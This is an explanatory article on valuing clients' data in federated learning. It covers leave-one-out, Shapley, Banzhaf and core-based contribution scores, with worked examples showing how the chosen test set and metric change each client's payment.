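# Data valuation in federated learning: what contribution scores should measure under fairness and privacy constraints

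## What is federated learning, and how can a client's data be given a value?

Federated learning is a way for several parties to train one machine-learning model without pooling their data. The parties are called clients, and a client may be a hospital, a company or a single phone. A coordinator, called the server, sends the shared model to the clients. Each client trains a copy on its own data and sends back only the resulting changes to the model, called updates, which the server then combines.

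McMahan, Moore and colleagues at Google introduced the term "federated learning" in *Communication-Efficient Learning of Deep Networks from Decentralized Data* (2016), with phones in mind. What people type and photograph would make good training data, but much of it is too private to collect. *Eleven quick tips for Biomedical Federated Learning* (Boutros, 2026) describes a similar problem in medicine, where the total number of patients may be large but their records sit in many separate health systems that cannot easily combine them.

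Data valuation assigns a number to what a dataset adds to a model. In federated learning, each client usually gets one number, called a contribution score. Clients have practical reasons to want these scores. *A Principled Approach to Data Valuation for Federated Learning* (Wang, Rausch et al., 2020) gives the example of reinsurance, where insurance companies that may compete with each other train a joint model of financial risk and need to agree on how to divide its earnings. Companies also worry about free riders, competitors who contribute little and receive the same model.

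Kuo, Yadav and Smith (2025), in *Research in Collaborative Learning Does Not Serve Cross-Silo Federated Learning in Practice*, interviewed 21 people who work on federated projects between organisations and found that adoption is still limited. Interviewees who worried about unequal contributions mostly meant unequal amounts of data, where a client with less data gains more than it puts in. One remedy they mentioned was to require similar amounts of data from every client. Counting records is a crude contribution score because it ignores the quality of the records and whether another client already has the same ones.

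### One round of federated averaging

Training proceeds in rounds. In federated averaging, the method that McMahan and colleagues proposed, a round goes like this:

1. The server picks some or all of the clients and sends them the current model, which is a long list of numbers (the parameters) $w_t$.
2. Each chosen client $k$ trains that model on its own data, usually for several passes, and ends up with its own parameters $w_{t+1}^k$. Its update is the difference $w_{t+1}^k - w_t$.
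3. The clients send their results to the server.
4. The server averages them, giving each client a weight in proportion to its number of records:

$$w_{t+1} = \sum_k \frac{n_k}{n}\, w_{t+1}^k$$

Here $n_k$ is the number of records at client $k$, and $n$ is the total over the clients in the round. The server sends out the new model $w_{t+1}$ at the start of the next round.

For example, three hospitals with 600, 300 and 100 records might train a model with a single parameter, currently at 1.0. After local training, their values are 1.5, 1.2 and 0.4. The new shared value is the average weighted by record count, 0.6 × 1.5 + 0.3 × 1.2 + 0.1 × 0.4 = 1.3. The smallest hospital's training lowered the parameter, but the shared value still rose. The average does not show whether that decrease was noise or the only sign in the system of a kind of patient the other hospitals never see.

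Federated averaging relies on every client in a round starting from the same model, which the server has just sent. McMahan and colleagues tested the effect of the starting point by averaging the parameters of two neural networks that recognise handwritten digits, each trained on its own 600 images. The average was a bad model when the networks started from different random parameters, but it did better on the full training set than either network alone when they started from the same ones. Letting clients train for a while between averages also greatly reduces traffic, and the method needed 10 to 100 times fewer rounds than a baseline in which clients send one gradient at a time.

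A client's updates can reveal its data even when the records never leave the client. For example, if a model works from counts of the words in a message, the non-zero entries of a client's gradient (the direction in which its data would push the parameters) show exactly which words the user typed. Two protections are common in this field. *DisAgg* (2026) defines secure aggregation as a cryptographic protocol through which the server learns the sum of the updates and nothing about any single one. In principle, this interferes little with training because averaging needs only sums, as *Practical Secure Aggregation for Federated Learning on User-Held Data* (2016) observed when proposing it. Differential privacy is a guarantee, obtained by adding random noise, that an output barely depends on any one record or, in its stronger form, on any one client.

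### Organisations or phones, rows or columns

*Advances and Open Problems in Federated Learning* (Avent, Kairouz and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes two settings that share little besides the training loop. Cross-silo learning involves organisations, typically 2 to 100 of them. The server can identify each one by name, and each is almost always available and may take part in every round. Cross-device learning involves phones or sensors, up to ten billion in principle. The server selects perhaps 50 to 5,000 of them for a round, 5% or more of those drop out, and a given device will probably take part only once. The server generally cannot address a particular device.

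Keeping a running score for each client makes sense when the clients are twelve hospitals. When they are phones that appear once and have no lasting identifier, there may be nobody to attach a score to and little money at stake per phone. Disputes over earnings and free riding therefore belong mainly to the cross-silo setting.

Clients also differ in how their data tables fit together. *Federated Machine Learning* (Yang, Liu and colleagues, 2019) describes two banks in different regions that record the same things about their customers but have few customers in common. Each bank therefore holds different rows of one table, and training a model across them is called horizontal federated learning. A bank and an online shop in the same city serve mostly the same residents, but the bank records their income and credit rating while the shop records what they browse and buy. They hold different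 columns, so training a model across them is called vertical federated learning.

Federated averaging fits the horizontal case, where every client can train the same model on its own. In the vertical case, no party has a complete row, so the parties exchange intermediate results during training. Each ends up with only the part of the model that belongs to its own columns, and they have to cooperate again to make each prediction.

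Even when the columns match, the rows rarely come from one common population. Hospitals in different districts see different patients, and phone users write in different ways. Such data is called non-IID, for "not independent and identically distributed". These differences are much of what makes valuation interesting, because if every client held a random sample of the same population, counting records would be nearly enough to value each client's data.

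### What a group of clients is worth

Any scoring rule needs some measure of how good a model is. A coalition is any subset $S$ of the clients, and the utility function $v(S)$ measures how good the model would be if only those clients had trained it. *Fairness-Aware Federated Learning with Trajectory Shapley Value* (2026) lists the two usual choices for $v$, accuracy and the negative of the loss (a measure of error), both measured on a separate validation set. It is convenient to set the scale so that $v(\emptyset) = 0$ for the empty coalition, which does no training.

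The marginal contribution of client $i$ to coalition $S$ is the change in utility when $i$ joins:

$$v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S)$$

A client's data can have a negative value. In *What is your data worth?*, Ghorbani and Zou (2019) scored 22 British health centres by what their patients' data added to models that predict cancer. This was not federated learning, because all the data was in one place, but the centres are comparable to clients. The Nottingham centre's score for colon cancer was clearly negative. Age is the strongest predictor of colon cancer in the data as a whole, but the Nottingham patients who developed it were not significantly older than those who did not. Ghorbani and Zou suspect that this made the model's predictions worse.

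A score depends on the learning algorithm, the performance measure and the other data in the pool, so none of this makes Nottingham's data bad in general. The same centre's data can help with one prediction and hurt another. Ghorbani and Zou say explicitly that they are not assigning a universal value.

A marginal contribution also depends on $S$, and there are many coalitions to choose from. The simplest choice is everybody else. Write $N$ for the full group of $n$ clients. The leave-one-out score of client $i$ is

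$$\mathrm{LOO}(i) = v(N) - v(N \setminus \{i\})$$

This is the utility that the group loses when $i$ leaves. Computing it for every client takes only $n + 1$ training runs, one with everyone and one without each client in turn. *Knowledge-Free Correlated Agreement for Incentivizing Federated Learning* (2026) mentions a weakness of this measure, which is that it overlooks interactions between the clients' datasets. A client's data may add a great deal to most coalitions but nothing to the one that contains all the other clients.

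### The Shapley value

The Shapley value, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in the early 1950s for cooperative games, uses all the coalitions. Jia, Dao and colleagues (2019), in *Towards Efficient Data Valuation Based on the Shapley Value*, give the most intuitive reading of it. Let the clients join one at a time in a random order, and credit each with the improvement at the moment it joins. A client's Shapley value is its average credit over all possible orders:

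$$\phi_i = \frac{1}{n!} \sum_{\pi} \left[ v(P_i^{\pi} \cup \{i\}) - v(P_i^{\pi}) \right]$$

where $\pi$ runs over the $n!$ orders and $P_i^{\pi}$ is the set of clients who come before $i$ in order $\pi$. Many orders put the same set of clients in front of $i$, and collecting them gives an equivalent sum over coalitions:

$$\phi_i = \sum_{S \not\ni i} \omega_S \left[ v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) \right], \qquad \omega_S = \frac{|S|!\,(n - 1 - |S|)!}{n!}$$

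The sum runs over every coalition $S$ that does not contain $i$, and the weight $\omega_S$ is the share of orders in which exactly the members of $S$ arrive before $i$. Those members can arrive in $|S|!$ ways, and the clients who come after $i$ can arrive in $(n - |S| - 1)!$ ways.

The case for this particular average rests on four conditions, which FAU DCN's *Evaluating client contribution in Federated learning*, a post from a mathematics group at the University of Erlangen-Nuremberg, sets out for federated clients:

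- Efficiency: the scores add up to the utility of the full group, $\sum_i \phi_i = v(N)$.
- Symmetry: if $v(S \cup \{i\}) = v(S \cup \{j\})$ for every coalition $S$ that contains neither $i$ nor $j$, then $\phi_i = \phi_j$.
- Null player: if $v(S \cup \{i\}) = v(S)$ for every coalition $S$ without $i$, then $\phi_i = 0$.
- Linearity: if two utility functions add up to a third, a client's scores under the first two add up to its score under the third.

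The Shapley value is the only rule that meets all four. (Readers who go to the sources should know that Jia and colleagues and Wang and colleagues both print the premise of the null-player condition as $v(S \cup \{i\}) = 0$. That must be a slip, since the condition concerns a client that changes nothing.)

If the scores add up to the whole, as efficiency requires, each can serve as a share of a fixed sum of money. Leave-one-out satisfies the other three conditions but not efficiency. Ghorbani and Zou say that leave-one-out fails their conditions for an equitable valuation, but the conditions they list are null player, symmetry and linearity, and it satisfies all three. The first two follow from setting $S$ to be everyone except the client or clients in question. Ghorbani and Zou left efficiency out, which is also why their version of the Shapley formula has an arbitrary constant in front.

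Linearity is the disputed condition. It is useful when performance is measured as a sum, such as the total loss over a set of test cases, because a client's score then splits into one piece per test case. Jaramillo Velez, Biczok and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Leave-One-Out*, give it little weight in federated learning, arguing that it assumes contributions are additive and independent, while real updates interact. This objection seems to misread the condition, which concerns adding utility functions. The Shapley value satisfies it however strongly the clients interact. There is still room to doubt that anyone dividing a budget would insist on linearity.

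### Three clients, two with the same data

A small game shows how far apart the two scores can be. Clients A and B hold identical data, and C holds something different. On a scale where the untrained model is at zero, the utilities are

- $v(A) = v(B) = v(AB) = 0.6$
- $v(C) = 0.3$
- $v(AC) = v(BC) = v(ABC) = 0.9$

Having both A and B is no better than having one of them, and C always adds 0.3. The three clients can join in six orders, and each row of the table shows the credit each client receives when it joins.

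| Join order | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|
| A, B, C | 0.6 | 0 | 0.3 |
| A, C, B | 0.6 | 0 | 0.3 |
| B, A, C | 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| B, C, A | 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| C, A, B | 0.6 | 0 | 0.3 |
| C, B, A | 0 | 0.6 | 0.3 |
| Average (Shapley value) | 0.3 | 0.3 | 0.3 |
| Leave-one-out score | 0 | 0 | 0.3 |

Whichever of A and B arrives first is credited with the full 0.6, and each arrives first in half of the orders, so each averages 0.3. The coalition formula gives the same answer. For A, the weights are 1/3 for the empty coalition, 1/6 for {B}, 1/6 for {C} and 1/3 for {B, C}, and A's marginal contributions to them are 0.6, 0, 0.6 and 0. The weighted sum is 0.2 + 0 + 0.1 + 0 = 0.3.

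Leave-one-out compares the full group's result, 0.9, with the result when one client is removed. A scores 0 because the group still has B, and B scores 0 because the group still has A. Removing C lowers the result by 0.3, so C scores 0.3. The scores therefore add up to only 0.3, and two thirds of the group's gain is not credited to any client. Each zero correctly measures the effect of that one client leaving. But if the scores are used as payments, A and B both get nothing and leave, and the model falls from 0.9 to 0.3.

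The pattern holds beyond three clients. *When Does Data Value Reduce to Class Balance?* (2026) analyzes a model in which the data consists of groups of interchangeable points, and any one point provides its group's whole value $\rho$. In a group of $m \geq 2$ points, leave-one-out gives each point zero. The Shapley value gives each $\rho / m$, because each is equally likely to be added first. In the game above, A and B form such a group, with $\rho = 0.6$ and $m = 2$. *Constraint-Data-Value-Maximization* (2026) shows a similar pattern with a small neural network trained on eight clustered points. Removing one point from a cluster of several doesn't change the network's decision boundary, so only the isolated point has a nonzero leave-one-out score. That point also has the highest Shapley value, and points in bigger clusters have lower ones.

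The equal split may still look odd, because B's arrival halved A's score without improving the model. If B had never joined, A would have scored 0.6 and C 0.3. Yet B is not a null client, because it would have added 0.6 to any coalition without A, and the data don't show which of the two is the copy. Symmetry requires A and B to have equal scores, and because C's score stays at 0.3, efficiency leaves 0.3 for each of them. Someone who finds this unfair to A has to give up one of the conditions or use a fact that the utility function leaves out, such as who joined first.

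### The cost of an exact score

In the three-client game, the utility of every coalition was given. In practice, finding each one takes a training run. A group of $n$ clients has $2^n$ coalitions, including the empty one, and *TRIP-Shapley* (2025) notes that each nonempty coalition needs its own full run of federated training with only its members taking part. Jaramillo Velez and colleagues call this the retraining game.

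Five hospitals with a small model could perhaps tolerate training a separate model on every combination of clients, which takes 31 runs. Ten clients need 1,023 runs, or about six weeks of continuous training at an hour per run. Twenty clients need over a million runs, or roughly 120 years, while leave-one-out takes 21 hours for the same twenty.

Averaging over a random sample of join orders, instead of all of them, reduces the number of utility evaluations. Jia and colleagues showed that the number needed for a given accuracy then grows only as $n^2 \log n$. They reduced this to about $n (\log n)^2$ by testing random coalitions and working out the differences between clients from the results. But each evaluation generally still means training a model. When the data sits in one place, this only takes computing time. In federated learning, every extra run also requires the clients to be online,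 train again and send their updates again, to produce a model used only for valuation.

The Shapley value also has a problem that more computing power would not solve. Wang and colleagues point out that it assumes $v(S)$ depends only on who is in $S$, not on the order in which their data arrives. This is reasonable when the data is in one place, because the records are usually shuffled before training. In federated learning, however, different clients take part in different rounds, and training often takes smaller steps as it goes on, so the same data may count for more in an early round than in a late one. Wang and colleagues conclude that the standard Shapley value cannot be used for federated clients.

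## What changes when scores divide rewards among clients instead of finding useful data points?

The Shapley value might be the wrong score for federated clients even if it were easy to compute, because most of the evidence for it comes from a different task. Ghorbani and Zou used their version, Data Shapley, mainly to rank individual records in one central dataset. In three datasets with some wrong labels, they inspected records from the lowest score upward. They found the wrong labels after fewer inspections than with leave-one-out, which did about as badly as random inspection for two of the three models. Removing low-scoring patients from a disease-prediction dataset improved the model. They also trained a second model to predict patients' scores from their characteristics, and used it to decide which of 2,000 new candidates to add first.

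In each case the score helps the owner of the data decide what to fix, delete or collect. A federated server never sees the records, so it can do little of this. It scores clients, such as hospitals or companies. Unlike records, clients will compare their shares with everyone else's and can leave. Jaramillo Velez and colleagues describe the change as a move from measuring which data improves a model to dividing a fixed budget.

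Researchers mixed the two jobs from the start, though. Ghorbani and Zou also asked how to compensate each patient, and Ghorbani, Kim and Zou (2020), in *A Distributional Framework for Data Valuation*, considered how data is bought and sold. A record's score can differ a lot between the seller's dataset and the buyer's, so they averaged its Shapley value over random datasets from the same population to get a steadier price. Twelve hospitals that have already trained a model together don't need such a price, because their group is fixed and they are dividing what it earned.

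### Equal scores, unequal pairs

In the game with duplicate data, A, B and C each have a Shapley value of 0.3, so they would get equal pay. Now suppose the server can train with only two of them. A and C together reach 0.9, as do B and C, but A and B reach only 0.6. The server can't use the equal scores to choose between these pairs, and if it picks at random, it will pick A and B a third of the time.

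*Rethinking Data Shapley for Data Selection Tasks* (Wang, Yang and colleagues, 2024) compares a game of the same shape with one in which each of three clients covers a different third of the test data. On the scale used here, each client in the second game adds 0.3 to any coalition, so every pair reaches 0.6. The Shapley values are again 0.3 each, so no one can tell from the scores alone which game produced them.

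This happens because the scores compress a great deal of information. For ten clients, the Shapley value turns the utilities of 1,023 nonempty coalitions into 10 scores. Wang, Yang and colleagues prove that for any list of scores and any two coalitions, there are two utility functions with exactly those scores that disagree about which coalition is better. In the worst case, then, no method that looks only at the scores beats a coin toss. (The theorem as printed is slightly too broad. With only two clients, the difference between their Shapley values is exactly $v(1) - v(2)$, so the scores do settle which client is better alone.)

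The worst case covers every possible utility function, including ones that no learning algorithm would produce, so Wang, Yang and colleagues also ran tests on real datasets. For each subset size, they compared the highest-scoring records with 50,000 random subsets. On clean data, the top scorers did slightly better or slightly worse than the average random subset, and much worse than the best one. When they flipped some of the labels, Data Shapley improved a lot, and with many flipped labels it came close to the best random subset or beat it. This fits another of their theorems, that picking the highest scorers is optimal if swapping a bad record for a clean one never lowers utility and the number to pick equals the number of clean records.

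They prove that Data Shapley also selects data optimally when utility is an increasing function of a sum of fixed weights, one per record. The duplicate-data game doesn't meet this condition. B alone has higher utility than C alone (0.6 to 0.3), so B would need the larger weight, but A with C has higher utility than A with B (0.9 to 0.6), which would require the opposite.

Later work mostly accepts this criticism and tries to repair selection. Chi, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Unifying and Optimizing Data Values for Selection via Sequential Decision-Making*, treat selection as a series of choices, each of which should depend on what is already in the set. Ranking by a fixed score ignores that dependence. They find that it does worse as the curvature of the utility function rises, where curvature is

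$$c = 1 - \min_i \frac{v(N) - v(N \setminus \{i\})}{v(\{i\})}$$

In the duplicate-data game, A adds 0.6 on its own and nothing when B and C are already included, so the curvature is 1, the maximum. A greedy procedure still selects the best pair. It picks A first. B would then add 0 and C would add 0.3, so it picks C next.

Tian, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Is Data Shapley Not Better than Random in Data Selection?*, keep the Shapley value but compute it separately for each test case. They then look for the group that maximises $\sum_t F(s_t)$, where $s_t$ is the sum of the group's Shapley values on test case $t$ and $F$ is a function with diminishing returns. Take ten test cases. The data that A and B share solves six of them, C's data solves three, and nobody's data solves the last. On each of the six, A and B have a Shapley value of 1/2 and C has 0. On each of the three, C has 1. Leaving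 out the unsolved case, which adds the same amount to both totals, choosing A and B gives $6F(1) + 3F(0)$, while choosing A and C gives $6F(1/2) + 3F(1)$. The second total is larger by

$$6F(1/2) - 3F(0) - 3F(1)$$

This is zero if $F$ is a straight line, which brings back the tie, and positive if $F$ has diminishing returns. Tian and colleagues' experiments ranged from logistic regression to fine-tuning a language model with 7 billion parameters, and the method beat both random selection and plain Data Shapley at every subset size.

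The Shapley value may still be a good way to divide pay, because selection compares groups of clients, whereas pay needs one number per client. A good selection procedure can also be a poor pay rule. For example, if each client were paid for what it adds when the greedy procedure picks it, A would get 0.6, C 0.3 and B nothing, even though A and B have identical data and the procedure picked A first only because of a tie-break.

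### What each use requires of a score

A server might use a score for at least five purposes, including payment and selection, and each places different requirements on the score.

| Use | Ranking or magnitude | Meaningful zero point | Sum that fits a budget | Stability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Payment | Magnitude | Yes, for clients that add nothing | Yes | High, because every change moves money |
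| Model reward (better models for better contributors) | Magnitude | Yes, to set the lowest reward | No, because models can be copied | High when the models go out |
| Aggregation weight | Relative magnitude | Yes, to ignore an update entirely | Weights must sum to one | Moderate, because errors can average out over rounds |
| Client selection | Ranking, preferably of groups | No | No, only a limit on numbers | Mainly near the cut-off |
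| Exclusion | Bottom of the ranking | Yes, to tell useless from harmful | No | High, because expulsion is hard to undo |

When scores divide rewards, their magnitudes matter as well as their order, as an example from Jaramillo Velez and colleagues shows. Scores of 0.01, 0.02 and 0.97 rank three clients in the same order as scores of 0.32, 0.33 and 0.35. If the clients share $10,000 in proportion to their scores, they receive $100, $200 and $9,700 under the first set, and $3,200, $3,300 and $3,500 under the second.

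Researchers often judge a score that takes little compute by its rank correlation with one that takes more. A correlation of 1 means the two scores put clients in the same order, but it doesn't show whether their magnitudes match. Jaramillo Velez and colleagues tested two new scores of their own against the full retraining Shapley value, for nine clients with brain scans. The rank correlations were almost the same, 0.971 and 0.975, but the distances in magnitude were 0.775 and 0.205. Either score would work about equally well for choosing the best three clients, but the first is nearly four times as far off for dividing money.

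Even that distance doesn't reflect how far the scores are from zero, because Jaramillo Velez and colleagues subtract the lowest score from every score and divide the results by their mean before measuring it. Scores of 0.32, 0.33 and 0.35 become 0, 0.75 and 2.25, and so do scores of 0, 0.01 and 0.03. But the first set would split the $10,000 into $3,200, $3,300 and $3,500, while the second would split it into $0, $2,500 and $7,500.

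Exclusion also needs a zero point, because some client always gets the lowest score, even if every client is helping. In another of their experiments, one client trained on false labels, and they counted how often it scored lowest. That is a reasonable test when exactly one client is known to be bad. A real server doesn't have this information, and if it always expelled the lowest scorer, it would eventually expel a client that was helping.

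### Can efficiency or linearity go?

In *Improving Fairness for Data Valuation in Horizontal Federated Learning*, Fan, Fang and colleagues (2021) drop efficiency, one of the Shapley value's four conditions, because they care only about clients' relative contributions. They repeat Ghorbani and Zou's claim that the other three conditions determine the Shapley formula up to a constant factor.

Without efficiency, the other Shapley conditions do not determine the Shapley values, even up to a constant multiple. Leave-one-out also meets these conditions, and its scores in the duplicate-data game are not a multiple of the Shapley values. As Kwon and Zou (2021) state in *Beta Shapley*, the conditions allow a family of rules called semivalues, a result game theorists proved in 1981. A semivalue is an average of a client's marginal contributions, with weights that depend only on the size of the coalition.

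The duplicate-data game shows how much the weights matter. Let $p_0$, $p_1$ and $p_2$ be the total weights on coalitions of zero, one and two other clients, with $p_0 + p_1 + p_2 = 1$. C adds 0.3 to everything, so it scores 0.3 whatever the weights. A adds 0.6 to the empty coalition, 0.3 on average to a single client and nothing to the other two together, so

$$\phi_A = \phi_B = 0.6\,p_0 + 0.3\,p_1$$

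The Shapley value sets all three weights to 1/3, so A ties with C. With all the weight on $p_0$, A scores twice as much as C. Leave-one-out puts all the weight on $p_2$, and A scores zero. Fan and colleagues want relative contributions, but these depend on weights that their three conditions don't determine. Requiring efficiency would determine them, because Kwon and Zou prove that only one semivalue remains once the total of the scores is fixed for every utility function.

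Kwon and Zou drop efficiency partly because multiplying every score by a constant doesn't change the ranking, and a ranking is enough to find bad labels. Dropping it also lets them put more weight on small coalitions, which they want because the effect of one record on a large dataset tends to disappear in the noise. In their tests with 200 records, a tenth of them mislabelled, the marginal contributions of good and bad records became indistinguishable in coalitions of more than about 150.

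Giving more weight to small groups of clients reduces statistical noise, which is sensible for finding bad labels, but it also changes how much each client is paid when scores divide a reward. With three clients, the Beta(4, 1) setting of Beta Shapley gives weights of about 0.67, 0.27 and 0.07 to what a client adds when it joins zero, one or two others. A and B, which hold duplicate data, would then score 0.48 each, and C, which holds unique data, would see its share of a fixed budget fall from 33% to 24%.

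*Data Banzhaf* (Wang and Jia, 2022) points out that utility is usually not measured in money, so scores have no particular reason to add up to it. This also holds when scores are used for payment, because a server can turn any set of positive scores into shares of a budget by dividing each by the total. But rescaling doesn't show how to handle negative scores, and the shares become unstable when the total is close to zero.

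Jaramillo Velez and colleagues instead keep efficiency, because clients usually divide a fixed budget. They rescale their scores to make them efficient, which also makes them nonlinear. They regard linearity as a technical condition useful mainly for proving uniqueness, not as a requirement of fairness. They also say that no score can be both linear and efficient under secure aggregation. This is too strong, because dividing $v(N)$ equally among the clients is linear and efficient, and it doesn't require seeing any single update. The claim is true if the score must also meet the null-player condition and there are at least four clients.

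Linearity is harder to dismiss as merely technical when the same clients work on more than one project. Wang and colleagues' 2020 paper on federated valuation treats it as a practical convenience, because the shares for each application can be computed separately and added up. Suppose the three clients split each project's earnings in proportion to what each could achieve alone. The duplicate-data project earns $9,000, so A and B get $3,600 each and C gets $1,800. A second project also earns $9,000 but depends only on C, so C gets all of it, for a total of $10,800 across the two projects.

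If the clients settle both projects together, their standalone values are $6,000, $6,000 and $12,000, and the budget is $18,000. C now gets half the budget, $9,000, which is $1,800 less than if the projects were settled separately. Under the Shapley value, C would get $12,000 either way. Giving up linearity is therefore fairly harmless with one project and one budget, but with several, it gives clients a reason to argue about whether to settle them together.

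Uniqueness is sometimes presented as if it proved that the Shapley value is fair. What it proves is that anyone who accepts all four conditions has to accept the Shapley value. For each condition, there is a rule that gives it up and keeps the other three. In the duplicate-data game they come out as follows:

| Condition given up | Rule | A | B | C |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Shapley value | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
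| Efficiency | Leave-one-out | 0 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Symmetry | Credit in the actual joining order A, B, C | 0.60 | 0 | 0.30 |
| Null player | Equal split | 0.30 | 0.30 | 0.30 |
| Linearity | Value alone, rescaled | 0.36 | 0.36 | 0.18 |

The equal split matches the Shapley value here only because the game has no null client. If a fourth client joined and added nothing, the equal split would still give it a quarter of the total, while the Shapley value would give it zero.

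Some of these alternatives have supporters. Hospitals that founded a project and took the early risk may well think that a latecomer with the same data deserves less. The uniqueness theorem need not change their minds, because they reject symmetry, which the theorem assumes. All four conditions also refer only to $v$, so what a client spent to collect its data cannot affect its score.

### The Banzhaf value and the core

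The Banzhaf value is the semivalue that gives every coalition the same weight:

$$\beta_i = \frac{1}{2^{n-1}} \sum_{S \subseteq N \setminus \{i\}} \left[ v(S \cup \{i\}) - v(S) \right]$$

The Banzhaf value also gives 0.3 to each client in the duplicate-data game. It differs from the Shapley value if, for example, a buyer pays $12,000 for a model that reaches 0.9 and nothing for a worse one. Only C together with A, B or both can earn the money. C completes a saleable model in four of the six joining orders, so its Shapley value is $8,000, and A and B have $2,000 each. C adds $12,000 to three of the four coalitions it could join, so its Banzhaf value is $9,000. A and B each add $12,000 to one of four, so their Banzhaf values are $3,000 each. The Banzhaf values total $15,000, $3,000 more than the buyer pays.

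Wang and Jia argue for the Banzhaf value because it is robust to noise in training. Training a neural network involves random choices, so two runs on the same data give different accuracies. They scored individual images five times, changing only the random seed. The average rank correlation between runs was 0.038 for the Shapley value and 0.001 for leave-one-out, so the rankings had almost nothing in common. They proved that, among all semivalues, the Banzhaf value tolerates the largest error in the utilities before it reverses the order of two points that the true utilities clearly separate.

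This may be because the two values weight coalitions differently. With ten clients, the Shapley value puts a tenth of its weight on the empty coalition, a tenth on the coalition of all nine others, and only 1/1,260 on each coalition of four or five. One unlucky training run at either extreme can therefore shift a score noticeably. The Banzhaf value weights every coalition equally, at 1/512.

This case is weaker for federated clients for two reasons. Noise easily hides the effect of a single image on a network, but a whole hospital's data should have a larger effect. The proof also concerns the order of the scores, which is what selection and exclusion need. For payment, the Banzhaf value still has to be rescaled, which makes it lose linearity.

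The core addresses a different problem, that some clients might do better by leaving together. It is the set of all ways to divide $v(N)$ that give every coalition at least what it could earn alone. In the game with the buyer, A and C can earn the whole $12,000 without B, so B must get nothing. The same reasoning applies to A, so C receives everything. Under the Shapley value, A and C receive $10,000 between them and could gain $2,000 by dropping B. A consortium that fears such a split has a reason to prefer the core, but A and B are unlikely to want to join a project that pays them nothing even though it needs one of them.

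Often no division of the rewards meets the core's conditions. In the original duplicate-data game, A and B could each reach 0.6 alone and C could reach 0.3. Giving each client at least that much would take 1.5, but the group has only 0.9. This happens whenever the values clients could reach alone add up to more than the group's value, which is likely when their data overlaps.

The usual remedy is the least core, which lets every coalition receive up to $e$ less than its value and makes $e$ as small as possible. In this game, B alone must get at least $0.6 - e$. A and C together must get at least $0.9 - e$, which leaves at most $e$ for B. So $e$ must be at least 0.3, and when it equals 0.3, the only solution gives each client 0.3, the same as the Shapley value.

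In *If You Like Shapley Then You'll Love the Core*, Yan and Procaccia (2021) argue that machine learning researchers settled on the Shapley value too quickly. A least-core division always exists, and they prove that it can be approximated efficiently to any accuracy. However, Benmerzoug and de Benito Delgado (2023) repeated their experiments and found that the sampled version of the least core is sensitive to important features of the learning problem, which makes it difficult to apply.

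The core also fits federated learning imperfectly, because it assumes that a client compares its payment with what it could earn elsewhere, and federated clients usually get the shared model as well as a payment. A's share is 0.3, and it could reach 0.6 alone. But if staying also gives it the use of a model at 0.9, it may not want to leave.

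## Which improvements should a score count, and on whose test data?

The four conditions behind the Shapley value don't specify the utility function $v$, so someone has to choose it first. Usually the server measures accuracy or loss on its own fixed test set, a practice that *Fairness-Aware Federated Learning with Trajectory Shapley Value* calls standard for Shapley-based scores in federated learning. The mix of test cases determines whose improvements count, so using the server's test set works well as long as the clients agree on what the model is for.

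Suppose hospital A treats adults and hospital B treats children. A's data raises accuracy on adult cases by 30 percentage points and does nothing for children. B's data raises accuracy on children by 40 points and does nothing for adults. If each adds the same to any coalition, the Shapley value and the leave-one-out score agree, and only the test mix matters:

| Adults / children in the test set | A's score | B's score | A's share of $10,000 | B's share |
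|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 / 0 | 30 | 0 | $10,000 | $0 |
| 90 / 10 | 27 | 4 | $8,710 | $1,290 |
| 50 / 50 | 15 | 20 | $4,286 | $5,714 |

The order reverses when children make up more than 3/7 (about 43%) of the test set. If the test set contains no children, B is a null client, so its Shapley value must be zero.

The 90/10 mix is reasonable if nine in ten future patients are adults, because the average patient then gains more from A's data. But if the hospitals started the project because nobody had a decent model for children, that mix gives B very little credit for the improvement they wanted.

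Linearity helps here. If children make up a share $q$ of the test set, client $i$'s score is

$$\phi_i = (1 - q)\,\phi_i^{\text{adults}} + q\,\phi_i^{\text{children}}$$

The server can therefore score each group of patients once and let the clients negotiate $q$ afterwards. *Efficient Data Valuation Approximation in Federated Learning* (2025) gives a similar reason for wanting linearity: new test data doesn't make the old scores useless.

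### Same test cases, different measure

Accuracy gives every test case equal weight, so a model that never detects a disease affecting 1% of patients can still be 99% accurate. In *Contributions Estimation in Federated Learning*, Chen, Li and colleagues (2024) prefer the macro F1 score when classes are very unbalanced. The F1 score for a class combines the share of its cases that the model finds with the share of the model's predictions of that class that are correct. Macro F1 is the plain average of these scores across classes, so using it moves contribution scores in the same direction as a 50/50 test mix does.

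The choice of metric can change the ranking of records considerably. Tamine, Vono and colleagues (2025), in *On the Impact of the Utility in Semivalue-based Data Valuation*, computed Shapley values for individual records in eight central datasets, once with accuracy and once with F1. On one dataset the two rankings were nearly identical, with a Kendall correlation of 0.95. On another the correlation was −0.47, which means that nearly three quarters of all pairs of records changed order. Banzhaf rankings changed less than Shapley rankings on seven of the eight datasets. Rankings of whole clients may change less than rankings of individual records, because changes in the values of many records can cancel out. But records from one hospital also resemble each other, so their values might all change in the same direction.

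The choice of error measure can change how much each contributor is paid, even if it never changes which model is best. Suppose A's data alone reduces a model's mean squared error from 100 to 25, B's data alone leaves it at 100, and both together reduce it to 1. B's Shapley value is 12 out of a total improvement of 99, or 12%. If the score uses the square root of that error instead, the error falls from 10 to 5 with A alone and to 1 with both, so B's Shapley value is 2 out of 9, or 22%.

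Diehl and Wilson (2025), in *Semivalue-based data valuation is arbitrary and gameable*, study several choices of this kind, again for individual records. One is what value to give coalitions too small to train a sensible model. On a credit dataset, that choice alone could change the median record's payout by about five times the average payout. This problem should be milder for federated clients, because even a coalition of one contains a whole hospital's data. They also warn that whoever chooses the utility function can easily search a list of defensible ones for the one that most favours a chosen group, and this applies fully to federated clients. A consortium would do well to fix $v$ before anyone has seen a score.

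### Who supplies the test cases?

Competitors have trouble agreeing on a test set because they can't show each other their records, which is also why they use federated learning. Tastan, Fares and colleagues (2024) add in *Redefining Contributions* that it is hard to build one set that evaluates very different clients fairly, and they mention public datasets and synthetic samples as workarounds. But a public dataset will resemble some clients' data more than others', and a program that generates synthetic cases has to learn from somebody's data, so its output will reflect the mix of cases in that data.

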